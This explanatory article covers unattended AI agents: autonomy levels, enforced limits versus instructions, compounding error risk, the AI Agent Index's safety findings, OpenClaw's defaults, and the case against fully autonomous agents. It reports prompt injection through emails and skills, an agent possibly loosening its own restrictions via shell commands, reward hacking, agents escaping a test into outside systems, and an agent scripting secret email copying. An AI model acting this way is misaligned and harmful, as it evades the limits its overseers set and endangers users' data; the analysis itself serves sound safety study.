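# AI agents that act without human intervention: their risks and the constraints on them

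## What an unattended agent is and how small errors add up

An AI agent is software in which an AI model, now nearly always a large language model, works towards a goal by operating other software. It might search a mailbox, edit files, fill in web forms or pay a bill. A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides whether to act on it, whereas an agent's output goes to a program that carries it out. An agent is unattended when no person approves or watches each step. Such systems have moved quickly into ordinary products, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents thirty of these products. People disagree about how much agents should do alone. Some researchers hold that nobody should build the most autonomous kind, others would accept it with firm technical limits, and others would rather experiment first and deal with problems as they arise.

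### The loop

A hypothetical agent works overnight for a small physiotherapy practice. The owner has connected it to the practice's mail account and calendar, written it a standing goal in ordinary English, and gone to bed. The goal is to answer routine messages, settle requests to move appointments, and leave a summary for the morning.

1. At ten o'clock a timer goes off. (A trigger, such as the arrival of a message, would do as well.) Until then the model was doing nothing on the practice's behalf.
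2. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, puts together a long text: the owner's goal, her standing instructions, notes from earlier nights, and a list of the available tools with a description of each. It sends this text to the model.
3. The model produces text in reply. Part of it is a request in a fixed format, a tool call: search for unread messages since six o'clock.
4. The harness reads the call and executes it with the login the owner supplied. The model itself has no connection to the mailbox.
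5. The mail server returns eleven messages. The harness adds them to the text and sends the whole thing, now longer, back to the model.
6. The model outputs the next call, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until it outputs a closing message instead, or until the harness reaches a cap on steps, time or cost.

The model itself keeps nothing from Monday to Tuesday. Only the file of notes carries over, and the harness loads it again at step 2. Names for the harness vary. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the nonprofit publishes its tests of AI models, uses the word "scaffold". In OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own machines, a single long-running process called the Gateway passes on the tool calls.

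Suppose the fourth message comes from a patient named Martin, who wants to move Thursday's appointment to Friday at nine. The model searches the calendar for "Martin", gets two results, and moves the wrong appointment, and a confirmation goes out. Every later step that night relies on the incorrect calendar, and the notes record the change as done. If the owner had been watching, they could have fixed the mistake in ten seconds.

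### Levels of autonomy

An agent's developer can choose how much its owner watches it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and traces them back to two scales older than AI agents: a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment and the levels of driving automation. Feng and colleagues illustrate the five levels with one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model, tools and computer the same at every level.

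| Level and user's role | The research agent of Feng and colleagues | The practice's mail agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1, operator | Suggests search terms and summarises a page on request; the user plans and does the work | Drafts a reply when the owner clicks a button |
| L2, collaborator | Reads and summarises reports while the user analyses data; the user can take over at any time | Handles rescheduling while the owner handles complaints, in a shared list |
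| L3, consultant | Leads the work, but checks its plan and references with the user, who can comment and pause it | Works through the mailbox and asks which patients take priority on Friday |
| L4, approver | Asks only for a login, or for a yes to the format of the report | Stops only for a refund or a missing password |
| L5, observer | Delivers a finished report; the user can read the log or switch the agent off | Does everything; the owner can read the log or switch it off |

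Unattended agents sit at L4 and L5. An L4 agent runs unwatched between approvals, and at L5 there are no approvals.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from capability, since a very capable agent may still have to ask before every action, while a weak one can run alone on a simple job. They separate autonomy from what they call agency as well, which is roughly the range of things an agent can do. An agent that does sums in the background all day, with a calculator as its only tool, has high autonomy and low agency. A developer who worries about a particular agent can therefore limit its freedom from supervision and its set of tools separately.

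Their proposed test for an agent's level of autonomy separates design from capability less well. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without user involvement. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator adds user approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. An agent that fails the first round because its developer built it to wait for approval gets the same rating as one that fails because it can't do the tasks well enough alone.

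The phrase "fully autonomous" also causes confusion because it can mean either a system able to run its own affairs in general or an agent at L5. L5 requires much less, since a developer can reach it by leaving out every means of intervention except the off-switch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, repeats a claim from earlier work that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That may be true in the first sense.

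None of the levels of autonomy implies that an agent has a will. The practice's agent starts at ten because the owner set a timer, and its "goal" is a paragraph she typed. Feng and colleagues build on a definition from robotics, where autonomy means operating for a long time without a human operator. They grant in a footnote that some people deny that artificial agents can form true intentions, and they use "intention" loosely for whatever prompts an action. Autonomy in this sense describes who can intervene and when. Whether a model wants or experiences anything is a separate question that needs separate evidence, and the answer doesn't change whether an agent moved an appointment wrongly.

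### Instructions and enforced limits

An owner who doesn't want the agent to delete mail can write "never delete anything" in its standing instructions or connect it through a login that has no permission to delete.

The sentence is an instruction. The model receives it as text, in the same stream as the emails, and it works only when the model follows it, which it usually will. It can fail because the wording is ambiguous, or because an incoming email contains an order to empty the mailbox and the model follows that order, a trick known as prompt injection. The restricted login is an enforced limit, because the mail server would refuse every delete call, no matter how many the model output.

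OpenClaw offers an example of each. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, found that an instruction in the agent's memory to put honesty before finishing the task made one kind of deceptive behaviour substantially less common. A reduction is about as much as one can expect from an instruction. The official security guidance for OpenClaw, which they cite, starts with containment: a sandbox (an environment isolated from other systems), a short list of permitted tools, and no web browsing unless the job needs it.

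A constraint is strict if it holds whatever the model decides. This can be checked on paper by assuming the worst sequence of tool calls the model could output and seeing whether the forbidden action is still impossible. A login without permission to delete passes this test, but the instruction "Never delete anything" fails it, however firmly the owner phrases it.

A strict constraint covers only certain actions, though. The restricted login doesn't prevent the agent from sending a patient an insulting email. A constraint also stays strict only while the agent can't change whatever enforces it; an agent with write access to the harness's settings may be able to restore the permission the owner removed. And software can enforce only rules it can check. It can easily cap outgoing messages at twenty a night, but a rule against sending anything embarrassing has to remain an instruction, unless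 the owner blocks outgoing mail altogether and gives up much of what she wanted the agent for.

An approval requirement can be an enforced limit or only an instruction. If the harness holds every refund until the owner clicks to approve it, the limit is enforced. If she only writes in the goal that the agent should check with her before doing anything important, the model's output determines what counts as important. Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem at L4.

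### The arithmetic of small errors

Let each step of a task succeed with probability 0.95, and let the task need twenty steps, all of them right. The chance of that is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

An agent that gets 95% of steps right therefore finishes only about 36% of twenty-step tasks. At 99% per step, it finishes 82%. To finish 90%, it needs to get roughly 99.5% of steps right, or fail about once in 190 steps. Feng and colleagues warn about this compounding at L5, where no user is around to interrupt it.

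A second formula covers occasional harm across many tasks. Let p be the share of tasks that end in something unsafe, such as a deleted archive or a leaked password. One task goes safely with probability 1 − p, and n tasks all go safely with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one unsafe outcome is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Hu and colleagues calculate that an agent with a 5% chance of an unsafe outcome on each task (p = 0.05) has just over a 92% chance of at least one in 50 tasks (n = 50). The 5% is illustrative, not measured, but 50 tasks is a plausible day for an agent that is always on. If the agent were fifty times safer, with p = 0.001, the risk over one day would drop to about 5%. Over a month at the same pace, or 1,500 tasks, it would be 78%. Keeping the monthly risk to 1% would require a p of about one in 150,000.

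This is a large part of the case for enforced limits. A good instruction lowers p, but the total rises again as the agent does more work. A strictly enforced limit prevents a particular outcome, however large n is.

Both calculations assume that the outcome of each step or task is independent of the others, though the first needs only that each step has a 0.95 chance of success given that all the earlier ones succeeded. In practice, much of the failure depends on which task the agent is given. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

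How that affects the second formula depends on the work. If the agent gets a random mixture of jobs from a large pool, the formula still holds, even if each job is certain to go well or certain to go badly. If it does the same job every night, the formula may not hold. Suppose that in 5% of 1,000 practices some local oddity makes the nightly job go wrong every time, while in the others it never goes wrong. After fifty nights, 50 practices have had at least one bad night. If every practice instead had a 5% chance of failure each night, independent of the other nights, about 923 would have had at least one. The total number of bad nights averages 2,500 either way, so correlation changes which practices are harmed and how often, but not the average total harm.

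Failures can also be correlated across users on a single night. One flaw in a widely used model, or one malicious email sent to every practice in the country, could cause the same failure everywhere at once. An owner who thinks of her risk as small and independent of other owners' risks would miss this.

Agents also repair some of their own mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes four errors in five before they do damage, a 5% error rate per step becomes 1%, and the chance of success on the twenty-step task rises from 36% to 82%. This probably explains much of why long tasks are feasible at all. Self-correction changes the result of the second formula less, because many unsafe outcomes are irreversible. For example, the agent can move Martin's appointment back, but the confirmation has already gone out.

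### How long current models can work alone

The usual measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a human expert would take, at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. METR also gives a version for 80% success. The time horizon measures a task's difficulty rather than how long an agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary by Naam that is sceptical of such charts, gives that model's time horizon at 80% success as 4 hours.

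Someone leaving an agent alone overnight would want a success rate above 80%. METR doesn't publish a time horizon for 99% success, since measuring one would take many more tasks. As a rough estimate, if failures came at a constant rate per hour of task, an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 14 minutes at 99%.

METR's newest measurements came out on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks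 that call for judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

The trend also raises a statistical concern, because a steady doubling time can hide unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

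Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October agents completed 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates varied greatly by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes long at Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

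Naam's conclusion that the benchmark charts are wrong seems too strong, because they measure something different and METR is open about this. It says that its tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The lower figures are probably the better guide for deciding whether to leave an agent alone, since real mailboxes are messy too. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction, which matters more for unattended agents than for any other kind.

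Even a perfectly accurate time horizon would be of little use to the owner of the practice. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and by the same reasoning a night of email is dozens of short tasks, so her exposure depends mostly on p and n. Nothing in the loop stops a run at the horizon either. If a timer starts a model with a two-hour horizon every night for a year, the harness will keep each run going until the model outputs a closing message or the run hits a cap, if someone has set one.

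## What limits deployed agents have today

A buyer comparing agents often can't find out what caps, approvals and stop buttons come with each product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which collects what the developers of thirty widely used agents have made public, shows that they have published little about safety.

### What the AI Agent Index found

Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its price, release date, sandboxing and any outside testing. They read documentation, websites and papers, looked at some interfaces through demos, and gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. They didn't test how the agents behave. The entries describe the agents as of 31 December 2025, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. Of the thirty agents, twelve are chat applications that can use tools, five mainly operate a browser or a whole device, and thirteen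 are enterprise platforms on which businesses set up their own agents.

Eight of the fields concern safety. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries. Developers therefore document their products fairly well but often leave out safety information. The enterprise platforms had the most gaps (66% of their safety entries), followed by the browser agents (60%) and the chat applications (44%). Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with all eight safety fields filled, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had one filled.

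| What the researchers looked for | Agents out of 30 | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 | Some enterprise platforms only let the user stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment |
| Autonomous operation with no documented way to stop it | 4 | Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n |
| A documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 | Mostly command-line tools and browser agents |
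| No documented guardrails | 9 | Guardrails are technical protections, such as restricted tools or defences against prompt injection |
| No published results of internal safety tests | 25 | |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 | The researchers found such testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex |

Many developers publish safety tests of a model without testing the agent built on it, which also has a harness, tools and a memory. The AI Agent Index website lists thirteen agents at the highest levels of autonomy, and only four come with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

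The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no evidence of a limit and "None" only when they had confirmed that the limit was absent. IBM, for example, may well be able to stop a watsonx agent in a way its public documentation doesn't describe. Developers commented substantively on only four of the thirty entries, so they checked few of the gaps.

A filled entry doesn't show that a limit works, either. Claude Code has all its safety fields filled, but it is also one of eight agents with known security incidents or reported security concerns. Security researchers may look harder at popular products, though. A documented stop button helps only if someone is there to press it. The counts are probably best read as a measure of what a buyer or regulator can check, and most of these products do badly on that measure.

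The counts also go out of date quickly. Of the thirty agents, 24 were new or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025, and a developer can change a default setting with a single update. The counts above and the product settings below may no longer be accurate in late 2026. The Index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally, which its researchers consider much more opaque.

### Approval in three products

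OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent runs on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, with a browser and a command line that has limited network access. The Index rates it L2 to L4. It needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. OpenAI has published a safety document specific to the agent, which covers topics including misuse, cyber capabilities and autonomy. The researchers' main worry is that the same chat window handles both simple questions and requests that set off actions on the web, so a user may not realise which they have typed.

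Comet, a browser made by Perplexity, operates at L4 to L5. After the user sends a request, it proceeds without asking for approval, and the user can't easily step in until it finishes. The researchers found no sandbox, no third-party testing and no safety evaluation specific to Comet. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, but no results for Comet. During 2025, security researchers found several weaknesses in the browser, including one that let text on a malicious web page act as a command.

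HubSpot sells software for managing customer relationships, and its Breeze platform lets a business create an agent by filling in a template. Breeze requires approval for the agent's actions by default. However, an agent that starts automatically, such as when a customer record changes, can run in the background without approval, which makes it L5. A business would use Breeze this way overnight, when nobody is watching the agent.

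HubSpot's Breeze agents work mostly with internal databases and the organisation's own tools, which the Index describes as a natural sandbox. This protects outsiders more than the business, since an agent confined to the customer database can still overwrite it. HubSpot had a security firm, PacketLabs, try to break into the system, but published neither the method nor the results.

Other products ask for approval at different points. Three command-line agents in the Index ask before they edit a file or run a command, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five offer a "watch mode" in which the user follows critical actions live, which doesn't help someone who wants to leave the agent unattended.

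A website can also restrict the agents that visit it, if it can recognise them. ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signs each request, so a site can verify where the request came from. No other agent in the Index does this, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Site owners traditionally use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages, but the file can't block them, and agents acting for a user often ignore it. Perplexity defends this by arguing that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant". Amazon disagreed, objected that Perplexity's Comet didn't identify itself as an agent, and sued the company in 2025.

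People who deal with an agent may not recognise it either. For 21 of the thirty agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. If the practice used one of these, Martin could easily think a receptionist had moved his appointment.

### Who controls which limit

At least three parties shape a Breeze agent. OpenAI makes the model, HubSpot supplies the harness and tools, and the business writes the instructions, chooses the trigger and decides which approvals to keep.

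Suppose such an agent emails 400 customers the wrong price one night. OpenAI tested its model without knowing this business's prices or which tools the business would connect to the model. HubSpot built the platform without knowing what every customer would use it for. The business chose to run the agent without approval, but it couldn't inspect the model. Each can reasonably point to something another party controlled, but they weren't equally able to prevent the mistake. HubSpot could have required approval for automatic runs, and only the business knew how much a wrong price would cost it.

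Platform companies often leave safeguards to their customers. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's agent builder generally offer guardrails as optional modules, and enterprise platforms usually leave it to the customer to tell people they are dealing with an AI. A small business may not know that it is responsible for these tasks.

ChatGPT Agent has a simpler chain, because OpenAI controls both the model and the harness and can see how people use the product. But OpenAI still has little control over the outside websites and tools that the agent uses. Most developers can't control both the model and the harness, since nearly all the agents in the Index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. This exposes many products to the same flaws, though it's easier for evaluators to study each model closely when there are few of them. An agent's risk also depends on its tools and autonomy level,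 so a buyer who relies only on the model's test results may underestimate it.

### How OpenClaw is built

OpenClaw leaves most of these decisions to the user, who both runs the platform and is the deployer. It is open-source software that the user installs on their own computer or a rented server and connects to a model of their choice.

*Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces OpenClaw to the Austrian software engineer Peter Steinberger, who launched it in late 2025 as Clawdbot. It was briefly called Moltbot before it became OpenClaw in January 2026. It isn't among the thirty agents in the Index, although it soon became better known than most of them. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports over 330,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers share code and bookmark projects. Stars indicate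 interest but don't measure how many people run the software.

OpenClaw's central part is the Gateway, a long-running process that passes on tool calls. It keeps connections open to services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and routes each incoming message to the right session (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*). It also manages scheduled jobs and holds the user's credentials, so anyone who takes control of it gains control of both the agent and its accounts.

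Some runs start on a timer rather than with a message. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the setup process creates a job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes, or up to 48 times a day, without a request from the user. In many of these runs the agent will find nothing to do, but any run in which it reads new material or acts adds to the n in the earlier formula for occasional harm. The user can change the schedule or permanently delete the job.

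According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the notes that carry over between runs are plain text files on the user's disk, so the user can open and correct them. But as Jin and colleagues point out, a mistake or a planted instruction can outlast the conversation it came from and influence later ones, possibly on another channel or with another person. OpenClaw also stores session transcripts on disk, where any program with access to those files can read them.

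Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are folders containing plain-language instructions for a task and often scripts. They share skills through a marketplace called ClawHub. A malicious skill can do harm through its instructions, which the model reads, or through its scripts, which the computer may run. Wang and colleagues report that Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills. OpenClaw's security guide advises users to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can change them.

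According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent can run arbitrary commands, read and write files, use the network and, if the user connects a messaging account, send messages to anyone. Ying and colleagues found that the agent had the same disk access as the user it ran under. Running it on a personal computer with saved passwords, tax records and family photographs is much riskier than running it on an empty one.

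### What OpenClaw permits by default

In October 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* described the software's defaults as conservative, which is fair for connections from outside. On an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from the same computer. Most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and the agent doesn't process the message until the user approves that sender. Group chats must be on an approved list. The main exception is the packaged "container" version, which is open to the network by default. The developers tell users to protect it with authentication.

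Once a message gets through, OpenClaw's default settings place few limits on what an agent can do. *The trust boundary* states that sandboxing is off unless the user configures it and that commands run on the user's machine without approval prompts. An agent with messaging tools can also send messages across conversations and services. If several agents share one Gateway, any agent that has tools and no sandbox can read the others' sessions.

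OpenClaw's developers defend the lack of approval prompts as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". They assume that the agent runs on the user's own machine and serves either one trusted user or a team whose members trust one another. The choice makes practical sense, since an assistant that stops at every command can't do much while its owner is asleep. But OpenClaw's guide warns that an email, web page or attachment can carry a prompt injection even if only the owner can message the agent.

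In the same guide, the developers advise users to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to rely on the model last, on the assumption that someone can manipulate it. They describe instructions in the prompt as "soft guidance only". The default settings are good at limiting who can talk to the agent, but they leave most of the limits on where it can act to the user. Someone who installs OpenClaw without changing the settings is therefore relying heavily on the model, which the developers advise against.

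That advice is to start with the smallest access that still works and widen it with experience. OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* offers a locked-down configuration that users can copy. It blocks all shell commands and the tools for automation and file handling, and it prevents the agent from starting or messaging other sessions. This leaves mostly a messaging assistant. The setup would be considerably safer for the practice, but the agent could no longer open a spreadsheet of appointments, so the owner would have to restore some access to get useful work out of it.

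Other recommendations are less burdensome. A company can give the agent its own machine and accounts, and keep personal password managers off that machine. For untrusted documents, the guide suggests a separate "reader" agent that has no tools and passes a summary to the main one. This makes it less likely, though not impossible, that a hidden command will reach an agent that can act on it, because the command would have to survive the summary.

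OpenClaw also limits how far an agent can loosen its own restrictions. As of May 2026, the built-in tool for changing the Gateway's settings blocked changes to the rules on command approval and let an agent edit only a short list of other settings. This protection applies only to that tool, though. By default, the agent can also run shell commands under the user's account, and such a command could presumably edit the settings file directly. If so, the restriction isn't strict in the sense defined earlier unless the user adds a sandbox or blocks shell commands.

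### What changed during 2026

OpenClaw tightened at least one important default in the spring. In March, Ying and colleagues reported that the Gateway exempted connections from the computer it ran on from strict authentication, a weakness they linked to the ClawJacked attack. According to OpenClaw's guide in May, the Gateway required authentication by default, and setup created an access token even for local connections. However, the Gateway still automatically approved new devices that connected directly from the same machine.

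OpenClaw still ran shell commands without approval prompts by default in September, as it had in May, but the guidance became more reassuring. In May the developers called OpenClaw "both a product and an experiment" and warned that no setup was perfectly secure. In the October overview, users who keep the defaults are "in good shape". A new user could easily take this to cover what the agent does on their computer, but the defaults listed beside it are mostly about who can reach the agent.

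Other companies now offer more restricted environments for running OpenClaw. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) promotes NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with rules on files and network access and asks the operator before letting the agent reach an address outside an approved list. NVIDIA is describing its own product, so this is evidence that the limits exist but not that they hold under attack. The approved list includes GitHub and Telegram by default, so unless the operator narrows it, an agent that has read private data could still send it to those services.

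## The case against building fully autonomous agents

With its default settings, an OpenClaw agent can write a script and run it on its owner's computer without asking anyone. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should build agents with this kind of freedom. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They reviewed research, product descriptions and industry surveys, and reasoned about how the risks change as people hand over control, but they didn't measure how often agents cause harm.

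### A scale of what the model controls

Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role left to the user, while Mitchell and colleagues rank them by how much of the program the model's output controls.

| Level | What the model's output decides | What people still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | How each path works |
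| Tool call | How a function runs, including the tool and its inputs | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which tool to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

The same agent can rank high on one scale and lower on the other. If the owner of the physiotherapy practice removed every approval, her mail agent would be at L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. It would be only a multi-step agent in this table, because it can use only the tools she connected. A coding agent that runs its own scripts but checks its plan with the user at each stage would be at L3 on the first scale and fully autonomous on the second.

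### How the risk grows

Mitchell and colleagues grouped the claims they found about agents under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and sustainability, and examined how greater autonomy affects each. They conclude that the risk grows for nine of the values, including safety and security, while for the other five more autonomy can bring benefits as well as risks. For example, an agent that does more alone saves its user more time if it is accurate, but if it isn't, someone has to trace a chain of errors.

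The risks grow with an agent's autonomy. At the lowest level, a factual mistake is text that a person can check. Once the model chooses tools, the same mistake becomes a wrong action, and errors build on one another over many steps. The access that makes an agent useful also makes it dangerous, since an agent that can pay for shopping from a bank account can also empty the account. Individually harmless steps can combine to cause harm. An agent that works through the screen and mouse looks like its user to other software, so it may delete files or spend money without setting off any warning.

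The paper draws the line at the top level because agents there can write and run new code. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the agent can access, so they can, for instance, block communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code may create a way around such restrictions that the developers didn't foresee.

This reasoning is plausible, but the authors' ratings don't support a sharp break at that point. Their detailed table describes the safety risks of multi-step agents as "impossible to predict or prevent". Taken literally, that would be a reason to ban multi-step agents too, which the authors don't want. The ratings are also judgments, and they vary within the paper. In the main text, autonomy can have good or bad effects on equity, and the risk from humanlike behaviour grows with autonomy. The detailed table reverses these two ratings.

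### What the authors would forbid

Mitchell and colleagues oppose developing fully autonomous agents, not just selling or using them. In their introduction, they define these as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They accept semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, though how acceptable an agent is depends on its task and how people are involved. They also think people should keep some control over artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) if anyone builds it.

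They acknowledge that some researchers want full autonomy, whether to understand human intelligence better or to help with problems such as hunger and climate change, but they find "no clear benefit" in it. That seems too strong, since their own table lists complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on climate as benefits of fully autonomous agents. They may mean that a partly controlled agent could provide most of these benefits, but they don't show that it could.

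Besides the ban, they ask for wide use of autonomy levels, reliable ways to override an agent, and new methods of verifying that it stays within its limits. They don't say who would enforce the ban.

### Bengio's three conditions

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he names three conditions under which people could lose control of an agent, which he credits to earlier warnings by researchers: "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it". The panel defines loss of control as people's inability to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

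A misaligned goal is one the designers didn't intend. Training rewards a model for a high score, so it can reinforce cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, as well as solving the task. The capability might be skill at finding security flaws. The environment includes the agent's network access, its passwords and any weakness in its sandbox. Bengio holds that all three were present in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems.

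If loss of control needs all three conditions, removing any one of them prevents it. Developers could try to change the goals that training produces, stop making models more capable, or restrict the environment. The ban that Mitchell and colleagues propose would mostly restrict the environment. The panel's immediate lesson from the incident, that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, also concerns the environment.

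The conditions aren't independent, though, because a capable enough agent can change its environment by finding a way around the restrictions. The panel's more serious concern is that today's safeguards may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them. That makes it harder to answer the argument with better sandboxes alone.

Bengio himself wants to work on the goals of AI systems. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of an interview with him, he believes current training inevitably produces hidden goals. The panel finds only that it can. Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, is a system built to model what is true instead of pursuing goals in the world. It would first serve as a guardrail on other systems and later as the basis for agents. He therefore objects to building powerful agents with present methods, but not to agents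 as such.

### The shared argument

Put together, the two lines of reasoning give this argument:

1. Developers can't reliably prevent a capable agent from pursuing something they didn't intend.
2. If such an agent can act beyond the limits people set, it can do severe harm before anyone is able to stop or undo it.
3. What full autonomy adds to a partly controlled agent isn't worth that risk.
4. Therefore, nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

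The first two premises are empirical, and the third is a judgment about acceptable risk. The conclusion is Mitchell and colleagues' own. Bengio's conditions support the first two premises, but the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* makes no recommendations.

The first premise has good support. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't certain, that the behaviour was a side effect of a safety measure, training models to resist prompt injection.

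Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to this way of describing such incidents. They argue that words like "rogue" draw investigators' attention to the model's behaviour and away from the environment a company designed and the decisions its managers made. Their argument is about responsibility, and it doesn't refute the premise that developers can't reliably control what an agent pursues. If that premise is true, the decision to give an agent network access matters even more.

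There is evidence for the mechanism in the second premise, but less for the severity of the harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and could easily occur in financial markets. John Thickstun of Cornell cautions in Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* that the science-fiction scenario, in which AI rapidly improves until people can no longer control it, hasn't happened. Both can be right, since OpenAI lost control of some of its computers and later stopped the agents. The panel warns that stopping these agents doesn't guarantee that more capable ones could be stopped, but it doesn't predict a severe loss of control.

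The argument then depends heavily on the third premise, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose full autonomy is worth an extra $1 million a year to a company, and a severe loss of control would cost $10 billion. Full autonomy does more harm than good on average if the yearly chance of such a loss is above 1 in 10,000. Neither the panel nor Mitchell and colleagues estimate the real chance. People who accept both empirical premises can still disagree about whether to ban an agent when nobody knows whether its risk is above that threshold.

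Many governments share the wish behind the third premise. In September, 22 countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. But a government can hold that view and still allow agents to run unattended within firm limits. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) calls agentic systems "a qualitative break" and warns that mistakes aren't always reversible. It still asks only for explicit criteria for when an agent must defer to people, a milder demand than a ban.

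### Where the line falls

It is unclear which agents the ban would cover, partly because Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy in two ways. In their table, a model that creates and executes new code is fully autonomous. ChatGPT Agent would meet this definition if it wrote a short script to add up a user's expenses and ran it on its virtual computer. It would not meet the definition in their introduction, as long as the virtual computer confined the script. A ban based on the table's wider definition would probably prohibit most coding agents already on sale.

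One reply is that a rule can be useful even when there is no natural place to draw the line, as with speed limits. The narrow definition also lets an evaluator check whether the limits hold regardless of what code the model writes. OpenClaw with its default settings on a personal computer would fail this check, while the same agent in a well-built sandbox might pass. The narrow definition is therefore better, though it turns the ban into something close to a demand that limits be enforced.

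A harder problem remains, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its developer permits. OpenAI's agents were semi-autonomous by design, but they were able to get past their network restrictions. A developer may not know whether an agent is fully autonomous until someone has tried hard to break its limits. Mitchell and colleagues do call for better verification, but until it exists, a cautious developer would have to treat any highly capable agent that writes code as fully autonomous, and the ban would again be very wide.

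### Automation that already runs alone

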